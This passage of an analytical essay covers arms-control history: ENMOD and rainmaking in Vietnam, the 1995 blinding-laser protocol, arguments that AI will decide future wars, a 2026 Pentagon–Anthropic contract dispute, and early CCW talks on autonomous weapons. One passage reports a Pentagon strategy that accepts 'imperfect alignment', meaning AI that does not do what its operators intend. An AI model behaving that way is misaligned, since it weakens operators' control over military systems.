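A government-wide review followed in May. Every agency except the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, thought some restraint was in the American interest. The Joint Chiefs preferred none, but said a limited ban would not seriously damage the country's military position. *Paper Prepared by Michael Guhin of the National Security Council Staff* summarized the review that August and explained why rainmaking was an awkward weapon. A commander needed trained crews in place, the right natural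 weather, and an enemy whom rain would hurt at that moment. Only the crews were under his control. Guhin concluded that the military case for keeping hostile uses of rain and fog "does not appear very strong", even counting the experience in Southeast Asia. *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)* had given Nixon the same judgment in almost the same words.

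Officials who spoke to senators in 1974 had a motive to play down a program that had embarrassed them. Guhin and Kissinger's opinion is better evidence because they were writing secret advice on what to negotiate, and playing down a useful weapon there could have harmed the country.

Much of the decline in weather control's perceived value also came before the scandal. Kenney had expected whoever led in it to dominate the world, but by 1967, four years before Anderson's column, the armed forces were using it as a cheap addition to bombing, with a few borrowed aircraft. Poor results help explain why few people fought for the weapon, but not why the flights stopped when they did. Historic Wings dates the *New York Times* story on the program to July 3, 1972, two days before the last mission, which suggests that publicity ended the flights.

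Publicity also produced the demand for a treaty, and many of those who wanted one were worried about future weapons. Pell said that rainmaking itself did not concern him much, but he feared it would lead to steering hurricanes or setting off earthquakes. The officials who had to agree to a ban, however, mostly thought the existing environmental weapons were of little use.

Rainmaking was not especially horrible by the standards of that war, so its low military value matters more in explaining the ban. Philip Handler, president of the National Academy of Sciences, called it "grotesquely immoral" to turn such science into a weapon. But Howard Taubenfeld, a law professor who testified in January 1974, could not see why it should be illegal to muddy an enemy's road but legal to blow him up at the end of it. Doolin said he would rather face a rainstorm than bombs.

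The case therefore fits the rule that states give up only weapons they value little, provided that value means how useful officials in the 1970s believed the weapons were. It gives less support to using the rule for long-range forecasts. Someone who applied the rule in 1947 and assumed that Kenney's opinion would last would have predicted that no great power would ever sign such a treaty.

### What ENMOD forbids

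The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in the summer of 1974 to hold talks, but the Soviet government also took the issue to the United Nations, which embarrassed Washington. American agencies still disagreed about how much to ban. The State Department and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency wanted to ban every hostile use, including rainmaking. The defense secretary's office wanted to ban only techniques with long-term, widespread or especially severe effects, so commanders could still modify local rain and fog.

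Kissinger recommended starting from the Pentagon's position, though he expected critics to notice that it left out "the only things we know how to do and have done". His reason was partly that outsiders would probably notice an attempt to change a region's climate but might never detect a small aircraft seeding a few clouds. The threshold therefore reflected doubts about verification as well as the Pentagon's wish to keep a minor weapon.

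The final treaty has a similar threshold. Its parties promise not to make military or other hostile use of environmental modification techniques "having widespread, long-lasting or severe effects" to destroy, damage or injure another party. Any one of the three effects is enough. The negotiators defined "widespread" as covering an area of several hundred square kilometers, "long-lasting" as lasting for months or about a season, and "severe" as involving serious or significant disruption or harm to human life, resources or other assets. These definitions are in the negotiating record but are not part of the treaty, according to UNODA's *Convention sur l'interdiction d'utiliser des techniques de modification de l'environnement*.

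By these definitions, seeding one cloud to soak a road for an afternoon would normally stay below the threshold. Popeye as a whole is harder to classify. Soyster said that in ideal conditions continuous seeding could join clouds into a storm about 20 miles across (roughly 800 square kilometers), and the program aimed to keep the ground soaked beyond the usual season. A lawyer could argue that this was widespread or long-lasting, while another could reply that the added rain was too slight, and too hard to distinguish from the monsoon, to count as the cause of any damage.

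The UN General Assembly referred the convention to its members in December 1976 by 96 votes to 8, with 30 abstentions. It opened for signature in May 1977 and took effect in October 1978, and the US Senate approved it 98 to 0 in 1979. UNODA's *Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Other Hostile Use* lists 78 parties, far fewer than the CCW has, and the convention protects only those parties.

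Lawyers still disagree about how much the treaty covers. In *A Sleeping Giant?*, Jarose calls the treaty's definition of an environmental modification technique "somewhat opaque" and argues that a proper reading could strengthen protection against deliberate environmental harm in war.

ENMOD also restricts only use. Pell's draft would have banned military research and experiments too, but Taubenfeld warned that neither superpower was likely to accept this. The Soviet military fired shells and rockets to suppress hail in civilian programs, and the American military lent aircraft for drought relief. Studies of how clouds form served both military and civilian purposes, so banning military work would have slowed civilian work as well.

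## The 1995 ban on blinding lasers

The protocol on blinding lasers was an advance ban, which states agreed on before armies had widely used the weapon in war. By contrast, states banned weather weapons only after the United States had used them for five years in Southeast Asia. Blinding lasers did already exist, however, and the US Army ordered fifty of them six weeks before the ban.

### How the weapons worked

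A blinding laser needs little energy because the victim's eye concentrates the beam. The eye focuses visible and near-infrared light, with wavelengths between about 400 and 1,400 nanometers, on a tiny spot on the retina. Human Rights Watch's *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) puts the increase in intensity at about 100,000-fold. The light does damage that doctors cannot reverse. It burns the retina, and a very short pulse can also burst blood vessels and fill the eye with blood.

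Binoculars and gun sights make laser eye injuries worse because they gather more light. Ann Peters, a consultant to Human Rights Watch, told the Los Angeles Times (1995) that a laser would blind a person looking through binoculars before it destroyed the binoculars.

American companies began developing these weapons in the mid-1970s. Stingray was a laser for armored vehicles, and Dazer was a hand-held one. The Army sent both to the Gulf War in 1991 but used neither. The most advanced was the Laser Countermeasure System (LCMS), which clipped onto an M-16 rifle and, according to the Army, could burn out a retina from 3,000 feet away. Its official purpose was to find and disable enemy optics and electronic sensors.

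The Chinese arms company Norinco was more open about what its laser did. At a 1995 arms fair in the Philippines, it advertised that the ZM-87, a 73-pound device on a tripod, could "injure or dizzy" the eyes. Norinco claimed that the laser could injure the naked eye at two to three kilometers, and the eye of someone looking through a 7x telescope at almost five.

By some estimates, the United States had spent more than $400 million on such lasers by 1995 without fully fielding one. On August 31 of that year, the Army awarded Lockheed Sanders a $16.8 million contract for 50 LCMS weapons and 25 low-power training units. The Army planned to buy about 2,500 in all, for $275 million. *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* (Arkin, 1995) gives lower figures for the initial contract, $12 million for 20 weapons.

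### The campaign and the American reversal

Sweden first proposed a ban in 1973, when few governments knew much about laser weapons. In 1986 Sweden and Switzerland asked an international Red Cross conference to condemn the blinding effect of lasers, but found little support. Sweden tried again in 1988 with a narrower proposal that allowed temporary dazzling and accidental blinding, but this also failed.

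That September the US Army's chief lawyer signed a legal opinion, reproduced in the ICRC's *United States, Memorandum of Law* (1988), holding that deliberately blinding enemy soldiers with lasers was lawful. W. Hays Parks, who prepared it, reasoned that whether a weapon causes "unnecessary suffering" can be judged only by comparing it with other weapons. Bullets, mines and shell fragments also blind people, and often kill them, so he considered the laser more humane. He also argued that no rule required a wound to heal by the end of the war.

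Parks also thought a ban would make the law contradict itself. An army could lawfully blind soldiers riding on a tank by accident while aiming a laser at the tank, but it could not aim a laser at a soldier walking ten meters away.

The Red Cross held four meetings of experts between 1989 and 1991, and their findings weakened the comparison with bullets. *Blinding Laser Weapons* (Peters 1996) reports that conventional weapons such as rifles kill only about a quarter of the people they injure, and that about half of the wounded in modern wars return to duty within fifty days, while soldiers blinded by lasers never do. For most victims, the alternative to blindness was an injury they might recover from. In 1994 the Red Cross published a pamphlet that linked lasers to the gas that had blinded soldiers in the First World War, an example of the "grafting" that Price described.

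At least 25 governments supported a ban by early 1995, but the United States still opposed one. In January its delegate Michael Matheson said any humanitarian benefit of a ban would be too small to justify hindering the legitimate use of lasers on the battlefield. President Clinton wrote to members of Congress in February that negotiations on lasers would distract from the more urgent problem of land mines.

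In May, Human Rights Watch (1995) published details of ten American laser programs, many of them previously unknown to the public, and warned that the Army was about to start producing the LCMS. At the end of July, 51 members of Congress asked Defense Secretary William Perry to prohibit deliberate blinding.

Perry reversed American policy on September 1, the day after the Army signed the LCMS contract. He prohibited the use of lasers "specifically designed to cause permanent blindness of unenhanced vision" and said the department would support negotiations for a ban. Human Rights Watch suspected he had chosen these words so that every existing program could continue. But on October 5 his deputy ordered the end of the LCMS. States adopted the ban in Vienna on October 13 (Doswald-Beck, 1996, *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*). It became Protocol IV of the CCW.

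### What the protocol forbids

Article 1 closely follows Perry's statement. In the United Nations' *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995), it prohibits using any laser weapon that is "specifically designed" to blind unenhanced vision permanently, whether blinding is the weapon's only purpose in combat or "one of their combat functions". It also forbids transferring such weapons to anyone. Almost every phrase narrows or widens the ban:

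- **"Specifically designed."** The test is what the weapon's makers built it to do. A laser that can blind people is legal if its designers intended it for something else.
- **"One of their combat functions."** A government cannot save a blinding weapon by giving it a second use. The Red Cross proposed this rule, and the United States accepted it.
- **"Permanent blindness."** A laser designed to dazzle someone for a few seconds or minutes is outside the ban.
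- **"Unenhanced vision."** This means the naked eye, or an eye with glasses or contact lenses. It does not include an eye behind binoculars or a gun sight.

Article 2 requires armies to take all feasible precautions against permanently blinding people with any laser system, including by training their troops. Article 3 exempts blinding that is an "incidental or collateral effect" of legitimate uses of lasers, including their use against optical equipment. Negotiators added the words about optical equipment in the last week of negotiations.

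The protocol bans lasers designed to blind soldiers looking with bare eyes or through glasses, but not lasers designed only to attack binoculars, even though a soldier looking through binoculars would probably suffer a worse injury.

Peters argues that this injury cannot be incidental, because the beam harms the eye before it damages the binoculars. She is probably right about the physics, but Article 1 prohibits lasers designed to harm unenhanced vision, not blinding itself. A laser without that design is outside Article 1 even if Article 3 does not excuse the injury. Arkin reads the letter of the law as banning only lasers used against the naked eye. This is closer to the text, although the test is how the laser was designed rather than how it is used.

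The Red Cross wanted the protocol to state a simpler rule, that "blinding as a method of warfare is prohibited", and France and Germany supported an explicit ban of this kind. The United States and Britain refused because they feared that soldiers who blinded someone by accident might face war crimes charges. Germany replied that these governments should worry more about their soldiers being blinded by lasers. Peters adds that criminal law often deals with intent, and that the draft already exempted accidents.

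The narrow wording soon led to a dispute over what the protocol banned. In November 1995 Parks wrote in another Army memorandum that states had not made it illegal to blind an individual enemy soldier with a laser, only to blind soldiers en masse. Two members of Congress complained that this reading would make the protocol meaningless. Perry rejected it in May 1996. He acknowledged that the protocol did not prohibit research, development or production, but said his department did not intend to pay for weapons it was forbidden to use.

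### Why other lasers survived

Armies already depended on lasers that could blind people, including rangefinders, which measure the distance to a target, and designators, which mark a target for a guided bomb or missile. The rangefinder on the American M1 tank used a wavelength of 1,064 nanometers, well within the range that reaches the retina. A 19-year-old German civilian saw a red flash and lost part of his vision while watching an American tank on maneuvers from about 25 meters away.

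A ban on all lasers that could blind would therefore have covered equipment that no modern army was willing to lose. Human Rights Watch did not want such a broad ban either, because accurate weapons can spare civilians. It found no technical way to distinguish laser weapons from rangefinders, because their wavelengths and power overlapped, so it proposed distinguishing them by purpose. Negotiators also did this, but defined the banned purpose more narrowly than Human Rights Watch had wanted.

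The protocol did not ban dazzlers because they are meant to impair sight only temporarily. During the Falklands War in 1982, the British navy reportedly used one to make attacking pilots turn away. It is unclear whether a laser can reliably dazzle without blinding, since the same beam may do either depending on distance, energy and the weather. Bengt Anderberg and Myron Wolbarsht, two laser experts quoted by Human Rights Watch, considered this almost impossible in daylight. A soldier in battle may therefore be unable to keep to the protocol's distinction between temporary and permanent blindness.

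### Was the weapon marginal?

Human Rights Watch called the lasers' military utility "very limited". In a large war, the United States could destroy a tank with a guided missile, so it gained little from disabling the tank's sights. Smoke and dust weakened the beam, and the operator could not easily tell whether he had hit anything. The laser apparently had to be exactly in line with a sniper's scope to stop the sniper. Peacekeepers and special forces would meet few electronic sensors, so in practice they would mainly target people's eyes.

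Human Rights Watch wanted a ban and relied partly on unnamed interviewees, but some of its best evidence comes from the Army, which had the opposite interest. In July 1995, after two decades of research, the Army admitted that it had not developed specific tactics for laser weapons. Brigadier General Jack Nix, who wanted more of them, had complained the year before that hundreds of millions of dollars had been spent without putting any into regular service.

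The Army's legal defense of the LCMS also weakened the military case for it. In 1994 its lawyers wrote that soldiers would use a laser only at ranges where other lawful weapons could also blind or kill the enemy. That made the laser look no crueler than a bullet, but if true, it also meant that the Army could already hit every soldier the laser might blind with other weapons.

The Spokesman-Review's *Laser-Gun That Blinds Ruled Out* reports how Pentagon spokesman Kenneth Bacon explained the cancellation of the LCMS. He said civilian leaders thought the weapon had little real value, and that its backpack was too heavy for a soldier to carry anything else. Bacon had a reason to play down a weapon his department had just given up, and the Army had been willing to order fifty in August. But Perry had also found little support for blinding among senior officers.

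The political scientist Charli Carpenter took the opposite view on the blog Duck of Minerva, writing that the lasers had "considerable military utility". She gave no evidence, though some exists. American military studies in the early 1980s described tactical lasers as "highly effective force multipliers". The Marine Corps later ranked a laser weapon fourteenth among 29 types of equipment it needed for close combat. In 1990 medical experts estimated that lasers would impair the sight of 25 to 50 percent of soldiers who went into battle without eye protection.

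Human Rights Watch cited that last estimate as a reason for a ban, but it is hard to reconcile with "very limited" utility. A weapon that could impair the sight of a quarter of the enemy's infantry would be very useful, especially since goggles protect only against the wavelengths they are designed to block. The two claims are consistent only if the judgment of low utility applied to the heavy, expensive devices of 1995, used by an army with plenty of guided missiles. A poorer army might have valued a cheap blinding laser more, and Human Rights Watch itself expected lasers to become lighter and more powerful.

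Crootof's position, that the lasers may have been effective but not uniquely so, fits the evidence best. Her example of an alternative, the dazzlers that American troops used in Iraq, is less convincing, because a dazzler was a poor substitute in daylight if Anderberg and Wolbarsht were right. An ordinary gun or missile was a better substitute for putting an enemy out of action. A laser could also frighten people off without reaching their eyes. In Somalia in 1995, where the American commander had forbidden the use of lasers to dazzle anyone, Marines shone one on the chest of a man in a hostile crowd, and the crowd scattered, presumably because people knew what might follow.

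So the lasers were probably marginal for the United States in 1995, and nobody knows how useful better ones would have been. This supports the rule that states give up only weapons they value little, but low value alone had not produced a ban. The United States opposed a ban for years, even as it repeatedly failed to field the weapon. John Gresham, quoted in Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Optical warfare*, blamed public stigma for the end of the LCMS. Jan Lodal, a senior Pentagon official, said both that many people were uncomfortable with blinding and that there were "no ascertainable military requirements" for it. Because the weapon had little value, the United States gave up little by accepting a ban, and the campaign gave officials a reason to act.

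The United States also stood to gain from other countries' restraint. Its forces relied heavily on optics, and the Marines warned that enemy lasers could stop them from using binoculars or even looking toward the enemy. In 1989 the United States and the Soviet Union had already agreed not to use lasers in peacetime in ways that could harm each other's forces, starting in January 1990. Peters lists four laser incidents between Soviet ships and American aircraft in the autumn before the agreement took effect, one of which injured a crew member's eyes.

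### Has the ban held?

The protocol took effect on July 30, 1998, six months after the twentieth ratification. President Clinton promised to follow it before the Senate had approved it. Crootof wrote in 2015 that no party had violated the ban and that no state had used permanently blinding lasers in armed conflict. Because of this record, campaigners cite the protocol in talks on autonomous weapons.

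"No known use" would be a safer description, because the protocol has no inspectors and the beam is silent and often invisible. A soldier can also blind someone with a laser rangefinder, which every modern army is allowed to own. American military intelligence thought Iraqi forces might have done this deliberately in the war with Iran in the 1980s, but could not confirm it. Widespread blinding would be hard to hide, though, because it would leave many soldiers with similar burns on their retinas.

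The ban has been less effective at ending work on lasers aimed at people. Human Rights Watch's *HRW Questions US Laser Programs* (1998) credited the Pentagon with cancelling several blinding weapons since the protocol, but found that the military seemed to be turning others, including the LCMS, into dazzlers "with just a less apparent blinding attribute".

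## The view that AI will decide future wars

When the Pentagon cancelled its blinding laser in 1995, its spokesman said the weapon had little real value. Its leaders now describe AI in almost the opposite terms. In the AI strategy of the Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the armed forces to become "AI-first" and to weigh risks as if the country were at war. Ten years earlier, Pentagon leaders had presented the military value of AI as a hypothesis they still had to test.

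### From hypothesis to premise

A Pentagon "offset" strategy makes up for a rival's strengths with better technology and new ways of using it. In the 1950s the United States relied on battlefield nuclear weapons to offset the larger Soviet army, and from the 1970s it relied on guided missiles and bombs. Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel announced a third offset strategy in November 2014. According to Nextgov's *Hagel outlines DOD 'innovation initiative'* (2014), his reasons were the rise of China and Russia, uncertain budgets and the need for private industry's expertise. He hoped for breakthroughs in fields such as robotics, big data, autonomous systems and 3D printing.

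AI moved to the center of the plan within about a year. *Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary Robert Work* (2015) reported that several internal studies had all pointed toward closer cooperation between people and machines. Work named five building blocks: software that learns from data, software that helps commanders decide, equipment such as head-up displays that assists soldiers, crewed vehicles working with uncrewed ones, and networked weapons that can withstand jamming and cyber attack.

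The Pentagon's scientific advisers believed AI had reached a turning point, but Work admitted that the department was "unable to scientifically prove it". He also relied on a bank's report, which predicted that smart machines would perform 45 percent of manufacturing tasks by 2025, up from 10 percent. The report advised businesses to adopt the technology early or lose ground, and Work thought this applied directly to armies. He expected to spend $12 billion to $15 billion on war games, experiments and demonstrations to test whether the five ideas were sound. He did not expect a lasting advantage even if they were, because commercial companies were driving the technology and everyone would be able to get it.

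Defense One's *DOD's Third Offset Strategy* (2016) reported that he was still saying in 2016 that the strategy "basically hypothesizes" a new era of cooperation with machines. By April 2017 he sounded more certain. In the memo that founded Project Maven, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017), he wrote that "numerous studies" had made clear that the department had to use AI more effectively to stay ahead of its adversaries.

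Maven began with the modest task of helping analysts who could not keep up with millions of hours of drone video from the American campaign against the Islamic State. Its software was meant to recognize objects and raise alerts, starting with 38 classes of objects, according to an official account on the Department of War's website. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists soon called its success "frankly incredible" and predicted enormous opportunities. Maven showed that the Pentagon could field AI in months rather than years, but it showed much less about a war with China, whose forces can shoot down drones and jam their signals.

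In July 2017 China's State Council published a plan to make the country the world's leading center of AI innovation by 2030. The plan deals mostly with the economy, but describes AI as a new focus of international competition. Chinese military writers expect "intelligentized" warfare to follow mechanized warfare and "informatized" warfare, which relies on computer networks and precision weapons. They expect AI to be used throughout sensing, command and the weapons themselves. In its 2019 defense white paper, the Chinese government wrote that this kind of war was approaching.

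On September 1, 2017, Vladimir Putin told Russian students that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. People often quote this remark but less often mention that he went on to say that he did not want anyone to have a monopoly and that Russia would share what it learned, as it did with nuclear technology.

The US Congress set up a National Security Commission on AI, chaired by the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, with Robert Work as his deputy. In its final report of March 2021, the commission warned that the country was not prepared to defend itself or compete in the AI era, and urged the armed forces to be ready for AI by 2025. It also opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons, partly because it doubted that Russia and China would comply.

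In his strategy of January 2026, Hegseth assumed what Work had wanted to test. He wrote that AI "will re-define the character of military affairs over the next decade", and that in a race "speed wins". He wanted the military to have the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. A "Barrier Removal Board" would meet monthly and could waive any requirement not set by statute. He also told officials to accept that moving too slowly is a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not quite do what its operators intend.

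The officials had some reason to become more confident, since AI improved greatly between 2015 and 2026. But Work also wanted his experiments to show how much AI would help an army against an opponent that had it too.

### Two claims about AI

Much official language combines two claims, the first of which is that AI will improve most of what armed forces do, as electricity did. The 2021 commission borrowed Thomas Edison's description of electricity as a "field of fields", and Hegseth wants AI in his department "from front to back". Two of his seven priority projects mainly bring AI to everyday staff work. The other five range from drone tactics and simulated battles to turning intelligence about enemy technology into new weapons.

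This claim is very plausible, but it does not mean AI is decisive. Electricity ran radios, factories and headquarters, and no modern general would fight without it. But every major power had it, so the advantage came from using it best. Work made a similar comparison with the years between the world wars, when all the great powers had access to tanks, aircraft and radios, and Germany combined them best. That helped Germany defeat France in 1940, but Germany still lost the war.

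States can also give up one use of a general technology and keep the rest, as they did when they banned blinding lasers but not electricity.

The other claim is that very advanced AI will give one state a decisive strategic advantage over its rivals. Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for this in his essay *Situational Awareness*. He expected AI to match human researchers by about 2027, then speed up AI research until it produced superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. Superintelligence would speed up the rest of science, including weapons research. According to AI Law Wiki's summary of the essay, it might make a century of discoveries in a decade, and a lead of even a few months could be overwhelming.

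Jim Mitre of RAND, an American research organization, gave a Senate subcommittee a more cautious version of this view in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025). He said artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks, might lead to the sudden appearance of a "wonder weapon" that gives a decisive advantage to whoever has it first. He treated a broader shift in national power as a separate possibility, and said that in past military innovations, adopting a technology well had mattered more than inventing it.

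These two claims call for different policies. If AI is like electricity, a country that falls a year behind can catch up, and one that gives up a particular use loses only that use. But if a lead of months is decisive, almost any delay looks intolerable. An official who believes only the first claim but talks as if the second were true will therefore resist limits that would put the country at little disadvantage.

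### Five routes to an advantage

People who expect AI to be decisive usually have one or more of five routes in mind.

One reason given for this view is that AI can speed up decisions. In a modern attack, a military detects a target, identifies it, chooses a weapon, approves the strike and fires. Software can shorten the middle steps. Work gave the example of a pilot who meets an unfamiliar radar signal. The pilot used to bring home a recording for engineers to study until they found a response, but learning software could find one during the flight.

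Software that speeds up decisions can be decisive only if deciding is the slow part. Suppose a strike takes 30 minutes, with ten minutes to find the target, ten to decide and ten to get a weapon there. Software that decided instantly would cut the time to 20 minutes. That would help, but it would not win a war for an army that lacked shells. The software must also decide well even when the enemy feeds it false information, and the enemy must be unable to buy similar software. Missile defense best meets the condition that deciding is the slow part. Work pointed out that Israel's Iron Dome already calculated which incoming missiles would land on empty ground and let them fall.

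Massed drones are another way AI could decide a war. A remotely piloted drone needs a pilot and a radio link, so the number of pilots limits the size of an attack, and jamming the link can stop the attack. Autonomy removes both limits. One commander could direct a swarm, which could overwhelm a defender who has fewer interceptors than the attacker has drones.

The swarm is decisive only if the attacker can build and replace drones faster than the defender can destroy them, the drones can carry enough explosive far enough, and no cheap defense appears. Autonomy also has to add a great deal to what piloted drones can do. Even then, drones might mainly help defenders, as the political scientist James Fearon guesses in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of papers by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). Attacking troops have to cross open ground,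 where better surveillance and more firepower make them easier to find and hit. The fighting in Ukraine offers some evidence on this. A weapon that made conquest harder for everyone would be important, but it would not let one state overpower the rest.

Better intelligence would be decisive if it allowed an army to find nearly everything its enemy was hiding. Successors to Maven might combine satellite images, radio signals and sonar to track every missile launcher and submarine. A first strike against a nuclear power would be the hardest test, because an attacker that missed a few weapons might lose several cities.

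Suppose an attacker has a 99 percent chance of finding and destroying each of a defender's 100 nuclear weapons. If the chances are independent, the probability of destroying them all is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 percent. At 99.9 percent for each weapon, it rises to about 90 percent, which still leaves about one chance in ten of nuclear retaliation. In practice the chances would not be independent, because a single undiscovered flaw could spoil the whole attack, and the attacker could not rehearse it realistically. The defender can also add decoys, bury weapons or keep submarines in inland lakes. Fearon therefore thinks AI is unlikely to give anyone confidence in such a strike.

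The requirement is much lower against ordinary forces. An army can win a battle after finding only half of the enemy's artillery. Fearon accepts that better targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. Such an advantage could decide a local war without changing the wider balance of power.

Cyber attack is Mitre's example of a wonder weapon. He asked the senators to imagine an AI company that could produce the equivalent of a million top programmers at the touch of a button. They could search an enemy's software for weaknesses and write programs to exploit them. The attacker would then strike everywhere at once, in what Mitre called a "splendid first cyber strike", leaving the enemy unable to retaliate with a cyber attack of its own.

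For such an attack to win a war, it must reach the important systems, and militaries keep many of the most sensitive ones, including those for nuclear weapons, largely disconnected from outside networks. It must also work the first time. The damage must last until troops or missiles can exploit it, because the victim will start repairs at once. And the victim must not have already used similar AI to find and fix the same weaknesses. Fearon thinks one side could hold such an advantage for a short time. If both sides have the capability, he expects each to worry that its own systems might fail, which could make both slightly less willing to attack.

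Faster weapons research is the most ambitious route, and the one Aschenbrenner relies on most. He illustrates it with the Gulf War of 1991, in which an American-led coalition crushed Iraq's large army. *AGI as National Security*, a set of unsigned notes on his essay, puts the coalition's technological lead at 20 to 30 years. If superintelligence opened a similar gap between the United States and China, the country ahead might not need a larger force and might even be able to neutralize its rival's nuclear weapons.

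A simple calculation shows how fast research would have to go. Let L be the leader's head start in years and s the speed of its research compared with the ordinary pace. If the rival continues at the ordinary pace during the head start, the gap at the end, in years of ordinary progress, is

gap = L × (s − 1)

A century of discoveries in a decade means s = 10. With a head start of six months, the gap is 4.5 years. A gap of 20 to 30 years would require either a head start of about 2.2 to 3.3 years at that speed, or the same six months with research at 41 to 61 times the ordinary speed. A lead of a few months would therefore be enough only if progress were much faster than a century in a decade, or if a gap much smaller than the one in the Gulf War were decisive. Aschenbrenner's defenders could accept either condition.

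New designs also have to become weapons. Fearon points out that even a brilliant plan for a drone swarm needs factories, suppliers, trained crews and thousands of small decisions by people who disagree. A superintelligence might speed up many of these, especially if robots did the work, but building and testing would still take time. The leader would also have to keep its discoveries secret. Aschenbrenner himself complained that American AI companies were practically handing their secrets to China, which would shorten the lead his argument depends on.

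Fearon's broadest objection is that conventional superiority is of little use against nuclear weapons. North Korea has a tiny economy, less than half of South Korea's population and 7 percent of the United States', yet its nuclear weapons make an invasion extremely dangerous. Even a country with perfect missile defenses would have to worry about bombs smuggled in by boat. Fearon also complains that people can answer any such objection by inventing another power for a future AI, such as controlling the minds of enemy leaders, and that this makes policy impossible to discuss.

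Fearon's argument is fair but not conclusive, since a general in 1900 listing the limits of future weapons would probably not have considered nuclear bombs. The argument is strongest for invasions of nuclear-armed states and weaker for everything short of that, including wars against countries without nuclear weapons. On present evidence, the first four routes could give large advantages, some decisive in a particular war. Only the research route looks capable of giving one state power over all its rivals, because it could improve the other four together. That route depends on AI much more capable than the systems militaries now rely on.

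### How the belief sustains itself

Fear of a rival is probably the main reason officials act on the belief without settling these questions. Work said the Pentagon plans around what potential enemies can do, whatever they intend. In 2015 he cited Chinese investment in robotics and quoted the chief of the Russian general staff, Valery Gerasimov, on robot units that might soon fight independently. He concluded, with his scientific advisers, that the United States was in the competition "whether we like it or not". The 2021 commission made a similar argument from China's plans. American strategies, which refer openly to dominance, give Chinese and Russian planners equally good grounds for the same argument.

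A government can reason like this without being sure that AI will decide wars. In the game described earlier, S is the payoff to a state that holds back alone. A leader who sees only a one in five chance that AI will decide wars may still find S too low to accept, and so keep developing military AI. The rival mistakes this caution for confidence that AI will work.

Governments also encourage the belief on purpose. Work recalled that in 1977 the Pentagon demonstrated a system of guided weapons called Assault Breaker. The Soviet army then held an exercise based on what it thought the system had achieved, and its chief of staff later concluded that such weapons could stop an invasion as effectively as small nuclear weapons. Work wanted to do something similar with AI by revealing some capabilities and leaving rivals to wonder about the rest. This may deter an attack, but a rival that overestimates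 American AI has a strong reason to build its own and to distrust any offer of restraint.

Inside the armed forces, money and careers now depend partly on the belief that AI will decide future wars. Hegseth ordered a funding review of any exercise or experiment that does not use AI meaningfully. He also asked for measures of how quickly units deploy AI and how much they use it. He wants to measure its effect on missions too, which could expose failures. But if nearly every exercise includes AI, officers will have little chance to see how well a force does without it, and they need that comparison to judge AI's military value.

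AI companies have an interest too. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), written by OpenAI employees, argues that AI will reshape the balance of power and draws on interviews with senior national security leaders. Officials who read it will find a supplier of AI repeating the views of people like themselves. Aschenbrenner later founded an AI investment fund that manages over $1.5 billion, according to a course page from Aalborg University, though he may simply have invested in what he believed. Because of these ties, agreement among officials, companies and investors is weaker evidence than it would be if they had reached their views separately, but that doesn't make the arguments wrong.

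Mistaken beliefs about AI could matter as much as the technology itself. Mitre warned that states may act on what they think a rival's AI can do, and that a misjudgment could lead to an arms buildup or a preemptive attack.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A 2026 dispute gave an unusual view of how much officials value access to frontier AI. Anthropic, an American AI company, had supplied its Claude models for government work since 2024 and had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. Hegseth's January strategy called for models with no usage limits that might restrict lawful military applications, and for "any lawful use" clauses in AI contracts within 180 days.

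According to Mondaq's *Developments In Anthropic Challenges To Department Of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, Anthropic accepted this but would not allow the military to use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or for autonomous weapons. The company argued that current models were not reliable enough to make lethal decisions on their own. The Pentagon replied that a private supplier should not decide how the military uses what it buys.

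In late February Hegseth threatened either to invoke the Defense Production Act, which allows the government to compel companies to supply what national defense requires, or to declare Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain. On February 27 President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. Hegseth then declared Anthropic a supply chain risk and told military contractors to stop doing business with it. The government had previously reserved this label for foreign adversaries.

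The military nevertheless kept using Claude. Hegseth allowed up to six months for a transition. In late March, The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* cited a Washington Post report that the model was "deeply embedded" in military systems and still supporting the bombing campaign in Iran.

On August 27 Judge Rita Lin permanently blocked the designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that she found Hegseth's two threats contradictory, since he treated the company as essential to national security in one and as a danger to it in the other. She also noted that the government was still discussing sensitive uses of Mythos, a newer Anthropic model. Another lawsuit over the designation was still pending when she ruled.

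The threat of compulsion, the continued use in a war and the talks about Mythos suggest that officials value frontier AI very highly. But they do not show that officials thought Claude itself was decisive. A government that believed this would hardly have ordered every agency to give it up. Officials more likely expected to buy something similar elsewhere. Lin found that they wanted to make an example of the company for its "arrogance", so pride and a desire to control suppliers explain part of what happened.

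The dispute provides even less evidence about the military value of autonomous weapons. Anthropic's two exceptions left the Pentagon free to use Claude for planning, intelligence, logistics and cyber operations. The Pentagon objected mainly to a supplier setting any limits, and it could have made the same objection to a limit on something it never intended to do.

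## Talks on autonomous weapons, 2014 to 2026

Since 2014, diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons in the CCW, the forum that produced the ban on blinding lasers. By November 2026 they had agreed on elements for a possible agreement and on two more years of work, but not on whether the result should be legally binding.

### From informal meetings to an agreed text

In 2013 the parties to the CCW asked their chairperson to call an informal meeting of experts on "lethal autonomous weapons systems", according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Experts met in 2014, 2015 and 2016. At the end of 2016 the Fifth Review Conference, one of the meetings the parties hold every five years, set up a Group of Governmental Experts that any party could join.

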